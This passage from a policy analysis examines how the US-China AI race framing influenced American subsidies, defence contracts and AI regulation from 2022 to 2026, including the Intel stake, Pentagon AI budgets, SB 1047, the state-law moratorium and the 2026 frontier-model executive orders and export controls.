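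Regular testing should show whether acceleration is widening the lead. CAISI measures cyber skills on a scale where every 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. The Decoder reports that American and Chinese models' scores have both risen since early 2025, with the Chinese ones consistently lower. If self-improvement were giving the leader a growing advantage, American scores should start rising faster while Chinese scores do not, even if the lag in months stayed the same. The gap on the Intelligence Index grew from 12 points to 19 between October and November, which would fit that pattern. But the increase followed a single round of American releases, and Moonshot's next model could close much of the gap.

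## How the framing has affected subsidies and government contracts

The race framing can move public money whether or not China is running the same race. Showing that it has done so is harder, because officials who want to fund something for other reasons can mention China to win votes. Four questions help to separate its influence from everything else that shapes a budget:

1. Does the measure's text cite China or an AI race, or do its sponsors?
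2. Did the measure follow a shift in the framing, such as the AI Action Plan of July 2025?
3. Does it match what companies had asked for?
4. Would it probably have happened anyway?

The most important test of the framing's influence is whether the government would have provided the subsidy or contract anyway, because a mention of China is easy to add and a company may ask for something the government already planned to give. The influence is strong if the subsidy or contract would probably not exist, or would be much smaller, without the framing. It is partial if the framing changed the size or form of something that had other causes, and weak if the framing mostly affected the wording.

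### Chip factories and the Intel stake

The CHIPS and Science Act, which Joe Biden signed in August 2022, provided $52.7 billion for the American semiconductor industry, including $39 billion to help companies build or expand factories. Its conditions target China by barring companies that take the money from expanding advanced chip production there for ten years. Chipmakers had lobbied hard for the law, and the Biden administration committed most of the factory money before it left office.

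Phenomenal World argues that rivalry with China made such expensive industrial policy politically possible after much of Biden's social programme had failed in Congress. It also mentions the shortages of the Covid-19 pandemic, which made dependence on foreign suppliers look dangerous. The shortages alone might have produced a smaller law, but it seems less likely that both parties would have agreed to this one without the rivalry with China.

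The AI race framing only partly influenced the CHIPS Act. Fear of China mattered a great deal, but AI mattered much less, and the law was more about who makes chips than who builds the best AI. It passed almost four months before ChatGPT came out, and according to an essay collection from the AI Now Institute, AI was only one of several industries it was meant to benefit. In spring 2023, a jump in demand for advanced chips gave the factories a new justification, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC decided to expand its American investments. Susannah Glickman, who wrote the collection's chapter on American policy, thinks promises about AI have long been used to justify funding ordinary improvements in chips.

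On August 22, 2025, Intel announced a deal that turned unpaid subsidies into a government shareholding. The government would release $8.9 billion that Intel was still waiting for and receive 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company. Of that money, $5.7 billion was CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make trusted chips for the military. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion in grants and to share in the resulting profits.

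Court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit suggest that Intel did not want this deal. Stan (2026), relaying a *WIRED* report in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, writes that David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes call the proposed terms unattractive, yet the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won the immediate release of the grants. A federal court hearing is scheduled for December 10, 2026.

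Before the government took a stake in Intel, Trump called on the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. In Intel's announcement of the deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke of American dominance in AI. Most of the deal's terms do little to counter China or strengthen American AI, because Intel was already due the money and already had to make chips for the military. The exception is a warrant that discourages Intel from selling its factories by letting the government buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of them.

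Trump seems to have cared more about getting something back for the grants to Intel than about the AI race. He boasted that the country had paid nothing for Intel shares worth about $11 billion. His administration also took a large stake in a California rare-earth mine, so it might well have demanded the Intel shares without any talk of an AI race. The framing had little influence on the Intel stake, even though rivalry with China had helped create the grants.

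Of all these measures, the Intel stake comes closest to support for a single company, but the money was unlikely to decide whether Intel survived. Intel already expected the $8.9 billion, which was small next to the $108 billion it had put into capital investment over five years. The government's visible backing may have been worth more. Shapiro urged Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers, and Nvidia later bought $5 billion of Intel's shares.

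Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, says the government's Intel shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and $24 billion on November 6. That still left a paper profit of $15.5 billion. Owning the shares gives the government a reason to dislike any policy that would lower Intel's share price, including policies that would help Intel's American competitors.

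### Data centres, power and the national laboratories

On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14318 to speed up the building of large data centres. It shortens environmental reviews and opens federal land to developers. As Ramzanali notes, it also encourages agencies to offer loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and "offtake agreements", in which the government promises to buy some of what a project produces. The order provides no new money, so agencies must fund this support from existing programmes. The Energy Department soon chose four of its sites for private data centres, including the Idaho and Oak Ridge laboratories.

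OpenAI and other companies had asked for this kind of help four months earlier, and the Action Plan presents data centres as a way to win the race. Biden had signed an order with similar aims in January 2025, so some federal land would probably have gone to data centres whoever was president. However, Biden's order offered fewer subsidies, and it also cited national security and American leadership in AI. The framing's influence looks strong here, because two presidents who agreed on little else gave much the same reason for helping the industry.

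The framing's influence on state tax breaks is weak. About forty states subsidize data centres, according to Ramzanali. In Missouri, a project that invests $25 million and creates ten jobs can avoid all state and local sales tax. The states are competing with one another for construction, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. Politicians in Georgia, Virginia, Ohio and Illinois have begun trying to reduce these breaks.

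The main federal tax break is also hard to attribute to the race. A July 2025 law lets businesses deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. This is valuable to companies buying chips for data centres, but every industry gets the same break. The law also raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% of the investment to 35%.

In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart its Three Mile Island reactor. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the project would help America "win the AI race". But the race framing had little influence on the restart, which Constellation had already announced in September 2024, when Microsoft agreed to buy the plant's power for 20 years. The federal loan made the restart, planned for 2027, cheaper to finance, though Constellation has to repay the money with interest.

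Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order the same month. The order uses the language of the race more openly, beginning with a description of a race for global technology dominance and comparing the mission to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million in investments, as well as collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The laboratories already owned the supercomputers, and the department had proposed a similar programme under Biden, so the framing had only partial influence. It gave an existing idea a grander name and the president's backing.

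### The Pentagon's budgets

The Pentagon cites China in justifying much of what it buys. For example, the *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* asks for $113.3 billion partly to "combat China's unprecedented military buildup", but also to secure the border and defend against missiles. A reference to China in a defence budget is therefore poor evidence that anyone was thinking about an AI race.

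The framing was only partly responsible for the growth in the Pentagon's AI spending. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military on AI. The Pentagon's funding request for AI then rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, Transformer reports. The increase was large, but less than half of the fivefold rise that the National Security Commission on AI wanted. Armed forces also adopt useful technology without being told they are in a race.

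The request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, was far larger. MeriTalk counts $58.5 billion for AI and for systems that connect commanders across the armed forces, including $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" to be built over several years. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives $29.5 billion for the arsenal in fiscal 2027. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a purchasing programme that had received no money in the previous two years. These figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

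The Pentagon wants to build its own secure data centres and fill them with its own chips. When DefenseScoop asked about the purpose, an official pointed to the AI Action Plan. This would be good business for chipmakers, but model developers and cloud companies had asked for something different, since they would rather sell the government access to their own systems. The Pentagon already had scattered groups of AI chips and would have bought more anyway. But it probably would not have asked for $29.5 billion in one year if the White House had not made AI infrastructure a national priority, so the framing strongly influenced the request.

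Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and the software that coordinates them, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group in fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says this would appear to be the biggest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

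The group took over Replicator, a programme that the Biden administration announced in 2023. According to Defense One (2026), Replicator was supposed to counter China with large numbers of cheap drones, but it struggled without steady funding or a permanent home. However, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also names Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats, and criticises the military for being slow to apply the lessons of modern battlefields. The China framing had only partial influence, because drones have changed several recent wars and the Pentagon would want many more of them even if China had none.

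Congress may provide only a small part of this money. The administration wanted $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion defence budget to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The whole $4.2 billion purchasing programme depended on the reconciliation bill, and only $1 billion of the money for the autonomous warfare group was in the regular budget.

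Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were still pressing for the $350 billion in November, according to *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026), but by then the midterm elections had made it unlikely. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reports that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about capping the defence budget at $1 trillion. The current chairman, Republican Mike Rogers, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026).

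The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill that would preserve part of the request by moving nearly $69 billion of the one-time money into regular funding. Its list of priorities includes munitions, drones, missile defence and shipbuilding, but not AI data centres. The list covers only the main items, and the bill is not yet law. Still, the omission is some evidence that talk of an AI race does not secure funding as easily as some critics suggest.

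### Contracts with AI companies

Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and Scale AI cited China when they called for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Scale's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. According to Transformer, Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

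The Army's August 2025 agreement with Palantir merges 75 existing contracts, lasts up to ten years, and caps spending at $10 billion. The Army doesn't have to spend the full amount, and some of what it does spend will replace purchases it was already making.

Personal connections may also have helped Scale and Palantir. Transformer notes that Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's top AI appointees, is a former managing director of Scale. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, advises Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. But ties to the Trump administration cannot explain Scale's deal, which came under Biden. The framing probably increased the budget from which both companies were paid, but it is less clear whether it decided who got the contracts.

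In July 2025 the Defense Department made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $200 million each, to develop AI tools for military use. The department spoke of keeping an advantage over adversaries, and OpenAI had asked in March for federal agencies to adopt AI faster. But the framing had little influence, because large organizations of every kind were already buying these companies' models and the department was unlikely to go without them. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks, just as the department was falling out with Anthropic.

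The frontier companies do not need this money to survive. Ramzanali puts 2025 revenue at $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic. If the Pentagon had paid each company the full $200 million that year, the money would have been about 1.5% of OpenAI's revenue and 5% of Anthropic's. By March 2026 each company had annualized revenue of about $19 billion, which reduces the share to about 1%.

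Palantir depends on the government far more than OpenAI does. Its revenue in 2024 was about $2.9 billion, more than half of it from government customers, and its ten-year Army agreement could bring in an average of $1 billion a year. Losing its government business would hurt Palantir badly, whereas losing Pentagon work would barely affect OpenAI's revenue.

The Pentagon's dependence on the companies is harder to measure. DefenseScoop reports that the department is working to build commercial AI models into battle management, threat detection and supply planning. Once soldiers and software rely on a particular model, replacing it takes time and retraining, even if the contract is small. The department has limited this risk by making similar agreements with four companies. When it fell out with Anthropic, it could turn to OpenAI, which would have been much harder with only one supplier.

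### Public money beside private investment

Some of the sums below are grants that the government has paid, while others are ceilings it may never reach or requests that Congress may refuse.

| Measure | Largest amount | How firm the money is | Influence of the framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act | $52.7 billion | Law, with most factory money committed | Partial |
| Intel stake | $8.9 billion, mostly CHIPS money | Converted from existing awards | Weak |
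| Executive Order 14318 | None set | Depends on each agency | Strong |
| Three Mile Island | $1 billion | Loan to be repaid | Weak |
| Genesis Mission | $320 million | Announced in December 2025 | Partial |
| Palantir | $10 billion over ten years | Ceiling | Partial |
| Scale AI | $249 million | Deal signed in 2022 | Partial |
| Four frontier companies | $800 million | Ceilings | Weak |
| AI arsenal | $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027 | Request | Strong |
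| Autonomous warfare group | $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027 | Request, $1 billion of it in the regular budget | Partial |

Excluding the two requests and counting the Intel money only once, these measures total about $65 billion over more than a decade. Ramzanali puts the five largest cloud companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at about $700 billion, a little below the Open Markets Institute's estimate. At that rate, they would spend $65 billion in about a month.

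The $65 billion overstates support for AI by including CHIPS Act money for factories that make chips for cars and other products, but it also leaves out tax breaks, state subsidies and the value of federal land and faster permits. A permit that lets a data centre open a year early could be worth a great deal to its owner and cost the Treasury almost nothing.

The two requests together come to $84 billion for a single year, or about 12% of what the cloud companies planned to spend in 2026. At that level of spending, the Pentagon would become one of the largest buyers of AI chips, and a later cut in its budget could hurt suppliers that had expanded to serve it.

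The race framing has most strongly influenced an executive order with no budget and a request that Congress has not funded. The money that companies could most rely on was usually provided for other reasons as well, so it is hard to argue that talk of a race has already brought AI companies enormous sums from the Treasury. The framing may affect their finances more through regulation or investors' expectations.

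Most of this support also goes to a whole industry or pays for something the government uses. A data-centre company can fail while its competitors keep receiving the same tax breaks and permits. Only the Intel stake gives the government a direct financial interest in one company's survival. OpenAI expects to spend more cash than it takes in until 2030, and a contract worth at most $200 million would cover very little of the shortfall.

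### Whether the spending buys public goods

The main argument for security spending is that it pays for what economists call public goods, which benefit everyone but which private buyers have little reason to fund. An army protects people whether or not they pay for it, so a country that relied on voluntary payments would have too small an army.

A phone company choosing between chip factories in Taiwan and Arizona compares price and quality. It has little reason to consider how a blockade of Taiwan would hurt the rest of the country, so it will pay less for an American supply than that supply is worth to the country as a whole. Intel described itself in 2025 as the only company that both develops and makes the most advanced logic chips in the United States. A subsidy can keep factories like Intel's open when customers choosing on price alone would not.

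The Pentagon has made the same case for a National Security Investment Fund, which it wants to set up with money from the AI arsenal request. According to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop, the fund would address "persistent underinvestment" in manufacturing, energy, communications and logistics.

Five companies plan to spend $700 billion in a year, which makes it much harder to argue that markets are underinvesting in commercial data centres. A subsidy for another data centre may pay for something its owner would have built anyway. Faster permits are easier to defend if slow approvals are holding up construction, but the public loses whatever protection the longer reviews gave it.

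The AI Now Institute's collection raises a different objection, which applies even when a subsidy buys something useful. It describes a "derisking state", in which government takes on most of the risk of a new industry and private investors collect the profits. Glickman's example is the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which made investment in new technology companies less risky for venture capitalists and gave them a say in which companies received public money.

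Public computing for researchers has the same problem. Many universities cannot afford the chips needed to study advanced AI, so the government started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource to give researchers access to them. The pilot combines government supercomputers with resources donated by AI companies. It provides a public good, but researchers also learn to use the products of companies they might want to criticize or compete with.

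Public ownership answers part of this objection. Because the government holds Intel shares, taxpayers share in the company's gains and losses. The Pentagon's own data centres would give the government computing power it could keep using if a supplier went bankrupt. Commercial data centres don't give the public that assurance, but they already have access to federal land and faster permits, while Congress has not yet acted on the Pentagon's.

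## How the framing has affected regulation

Governments can help AI companies by declining to regulate them, which costs the Treasury nothing and may be worth more to the companies than most subsidies. But governments decline to regulate for many reasons, so the main test of the framing's effect, as with public money, is whether officials would probably have made the same decision if nobody had mentioned China. Since 2024, American politicians have cited China when opposing rules for AI companies, but they have also cited national security when stopping a company from releasing its best models.

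### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of these models to write plans for preventing catastrophes, submit the plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch the models off. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm.

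Many opponents of the bill talked about China. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Kelly (2024), the head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said much the same in *States Play a Critical Role in America's AI Success*. In Khosla Ventures' *How a California bill could have national implications*, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, called more advanced AI in Chinese hands a much larger risk than "the small probabilities of sentient AI".

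OpenAI (2024) argued in a letter to state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, that chemical, biological and nuclear dangers were matters of national security, which federal agencies were better equipped to handle. It added that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China".

OpenAI and Khosla both wanted the federal government to take the lead in regulating AI, and both spoke well of Joe Biden's executive order on it. Donald Trump revoked that order less than four months after SB 1047 was vetoed. The industry kept arguing against state rules even though the federal government had withdrawn much of what was supposed to replace them.

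Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and his veto message did not mention China (Newsom, 2024). He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He disagreed with the view that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted".

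A governor can leave his real reasons out of a veto message, but Newsom had reasons besides China to veto the bill. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Zoe Lofgren, a senior Democrat in Congress, had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from Californians. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto without mentioning China, arguing that the bill would duplicate federal work and burden developers of open-source models. A year later, although talk of a race with China had grown louder, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The framing therefore seems to have had little influence on the veto, though it gave the bill's opponents a patriotic argument.

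### The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The vote is weak evidence of how members saw the China argument, because the moratorium was a small part of a huge tax and spending bill. The Senate could pass the moratorium through reconciliation only if it affected the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote it to require states to pause their AI rules if they wanted a share of additional federal broadband grants.

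Supporters of the moratorium repeatedly invoked China. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* said it "helps the U.S. beat China in the AI race". The Texas Tribune (2025) quoted Kelly, of the American Edge Project, making the same argument he had used against SB 1047. According to The Dallas Express, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the whole budget bill "non-negotiable for our national security" and praised it for creating a single national standard for AI. Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium was voting "to give a massive gift to communist China".

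On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, Axios (2025) reported. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it from inside the White House.

Opposition to the moratorium came largely from people with state laws to defend. According to Inside Privacy, the opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors' letter to Congress, according to PBS. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's musicians and other artists from AI imitation, and worried about the moratorium's effect on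 laws protecting children online. She negotiated a weaker version with Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the moratorium. Some Republicans also disliked putting popular broadband grants at risk.

Senators rejected the China argument less thoroughly than the margin suggests. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, so Cruz must have voted to remove it. He had little to gain by voting to keep it once his deal with Blackburn had collapsed. But if senators had believed that the moratorium would decide a contest for national survival, more than one would probably have voted for it.

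Tillis told The Dispatch that a patchwork of state laws would be a huge mistake, because in China "they're not doing this on a province level". This contrast is too simple. Wu (2025) uses "techno-federalism" to describe how central governments, local governments and markets together shape the AI race, and thinks that purely geopolitical accounts leave this out. American states also had practical reasons to regulate. Blackburn pointed out that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass laws for the online world, so the moratorium would have removed state protections without replacing them with federal ones.

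### The December 2025 order and the super PACs

Trump then tried to achieve by executive order some of what the Senate had refused. In December 2025 he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening states with the loss of broadband money. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that a draft of the order justified these measures by citing a "race with our adversaries" and criticized SB 53 as a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025), a critical opinion column, reports that Sacks insisted the order was not an "AI amnesty".

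The column also criticizes the administration for letting Nvidia sell chips to China at about the same time. To anyone who believes in a race to AGI, those sales make the order's talk of a race look insincere. Sacks could reply that selling chips and removing state rules both help American technology spread. Still, the Senate vote explained why the White House would act alone, and no change in China since July did. The framing partly influenced the order by supplying its justification, but the administration and the companies had already wanted to override state laws for months.

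A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depended on judges and on how much states wanted the grants. States kept legislating. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that leading AI companies were becoming more open to what OpenAI's Chris Lehane called "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws, creating something close to a national standard. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an Illinois bill, SB 315. China was still as much a rival as when OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but state laws had become more alike. This suggests that the cost of complying with many different rules mattered more to OpenAI than the supposed harm to national security from having state rules at all.

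Companies and their investors also put money into elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future. The group raised more than $100 million, according to Transformer, to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs, one for California and one for state elections elsewhere. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

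Such sums can deter a legislator from sponsoring a safety bill, and there is no record of bills that were never introduced. But the money had not produced a federal law overriding state AI laws by September 2026, when Garekar found Congress divided and without firm plans to regulate AI. Campaign money better explains why the proposal keeps coming back than why it has not passed.

### An order cancelled in May and signed in June

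In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to it because it feared the model might help hackers. Officials then spent weeks drafting an executive order on the most capable models. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily give the government access up to 90 days before release, so that officials could find and fix vulnerabilities first. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the draft explicitly ruled out reading it as authorizing mandatory licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the voluntary system.

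On May 21, Trump called off the signing of the AI executive order about three hours before the ceremony. He said the United States was leading China and everybody else, and he didn't want to get in the way (Fortune, 2026). Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had phoned him that morning. Sacks feared that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice, delaying new models, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called Trump, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

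This is the clearest success for the framing, because Trump gave competition with China as his reason for not acting. But the framing may not have been decisive, since Trump may already have been inclined to believe what Sacks told him. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation" and saw the order as something wanted by "doomers", people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe.

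The objection about delay also had some merit. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but acknowledged that a 90-day delay was a real drawback in a fast-moving field. They cited a recent three-month period in which companies released six models, enough to strain the government's testers. They also warned that if the order were cancelled, officials would still intervene in AI, but by making demands case by case and improvising rules in a panic after an attack.

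Others were pressing Trump to regulate. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had just asked him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79% favoured government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The group has a stake in such results, but the results make it hard to argue that Trump was following his voters.

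On June 2, twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes as nearly identical to the shelved one. It cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), those 30 days come before a company gives the model to other "trusted partners", which may be well before a public release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Participation is voluntary, and the signed version keeps the ban on reading the order as a licensing scheme.

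The June order refers to "adversaries" and "global AI dominance" but never names China. It presents the new models as both a source of national strength and a security problem. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, calls the order a fundamental shift from the administration's hands-off approach. That seems too strong, because companies can ignore the scheme. The China argument delayed the order by less than two weeks and probably helped shorten the review, so it had some influence, but Mythos was a bigger reason for the order.

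### Refusing a slowdown

Over the summer the administration considered a more permanent arrangement. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes an internally circulated draft order for a self-regulatory organization covering companies with the most advanced models. Such an organization writes and enforces rules for its own members, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does for American stockbrokers. The draft had stalled by August. This is weak evidence for either side, because it shows that some officials wanted a standing regulator but not who stopped them or why.

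By September, the companies were no longer the ones resisting restraint. When Dario Amodei called for slower development that month, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all indicated support, Garekar reports. Four months earlier, Musk had lobbied against a voluntary review.

Trump refused, saying that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way". He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart" president. He made his "hoax" remark in a phone call to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference and agreed with him about the risks. Nvidia needs its customers to keep buying chips, whereas an AI company that slows down can still sell its existing models.

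The race framing strongly influenced this refusal. Trump's dislike of regulation and the money flowing into AI were also reasons to refuse, but by then much of the industry had come to support regulation, and he kept citing the need to beat China. This doesn't fit well with the theory that companies use the race with China to avoid regulation. However much they had done to spread the idea of a race, they couldn't undo its influence when they wanted rules.

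Congress did no more than the president. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. But legislators had not agreed on a bill, and the election was weeks away.

Amodei's more specific November plan would require risk assessments, testing by outsiders and evaluators inside the labs, and would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. In December, Axios reported that Sacks had called it "regulatory capture", a charge he had also made in September. The charge is worth taking seriously because large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones can. But the plan applies to frontier labs, and the waiting period would most affect whichever company had the strongest model, often Anthropic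 itself. Sacks's objection also doesn't depend on the race with China.

### Security as a reason for control

If a company's product is vital to national survival, the government has a reason to keep the company healthy, decide who may buy the product, and stop the company from refusing orders. Arms manufacturers are used to this arrangement, in which the government buys from them reliably but forbids them to sell to most of the world. In 2026, AI companies began to get similar treatment.

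The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to allow any lawful use. In February, Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, or to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Claude as essential to national security and the second treated Anthropic as a danger to it.

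Hegseth chose the designation, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The break was never complete, and by May Anthropic had shared Mythos with the government. The first threat, to use the Defense Production Act, is more revealing than the designation because it made sense only if the military needed Claude.

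The White House imposed temporary export controls in June for a different reason. It feared that users could get around the safeguards meant to stop Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. It had no AI safety law to apply, so it used export law. A ban on exporting a model rules out an ordinary public release, because people abroad could use the model too. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *Politico*, says that the administration imposed the controls before it had put its voluntary scheme into practice.

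In late June the White House partly lifted the ban on Mythos 5 but still blocked Fable 5, without explaining why. It also pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners the administration had approved. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the controls on both Anthropic models were gone by mid-July, after the company had added more safeguards.

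A month after cancelling a voluntary review because it might make America lose its lead, Trump's administration was forcing companies to hold back the country's best models. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, called the result an "almost complete moratorium on new releases" and the method "almost vibes-based". The industry made a similar complaint. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association wanted a formal process to replace one-off decisions. Some companies were afraid to ask the White House for clarity because it might respond with more controls. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something close to this in May, although a new model triggered it rather than an attack.

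Before the May order collapsed, the administration had stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced less scrutiny, although British government testers found it almost as capable. The difference in treatment may have reflected the small gap in ability, or the bad feeling left by the Pentagon dispute. Outsiders cannot tell which, because officials can act on security grounds without publishing a standard.

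CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer law, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the investigation has produced no known penalty. But Anthropic has warned that it could bring significant costs and force changes to how its models work. The agency's decision to start with two of the most important AI companies suggests that their importance to national security has not made them immune from ordinary regulators.

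Talks with Beijing are also hard to reconcile with the idea of a race that only one side can win. In May, Transformer noted a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the US side. Bessent had just written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. After a summit in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios.

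Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders wanted humans to take part in all military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. The talks have so far given the two countries a way to discuss AI but have not limited what either builds. Both governments apparently accept that they face some of the same dangers, which Trump did not concede when American companies asked him for rules at home.

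### China's 2023 rules

China's rules on generative AI show that a government can ease the burden on companies while keeping firm control of them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final version, which took effect in August, was milder.

The draft required training data to be true and accurate, which no developer of a large language model could guarantee. The final text instead requires companies to take effective measures to improve the data's quality. The regulator also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content. It narrowed the rules to services offered to the public in China, which excluded research and internal business uses, and added language encouraging innovation.

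China gave companies more freedom in how they build models but kept its controls on content. Services must still uphold "core socialist values" and avoid anything that might undermine state power or national unity. Those able to influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the regulator. Companies therefore have very little freedom over what their models may output about the Communist Party.

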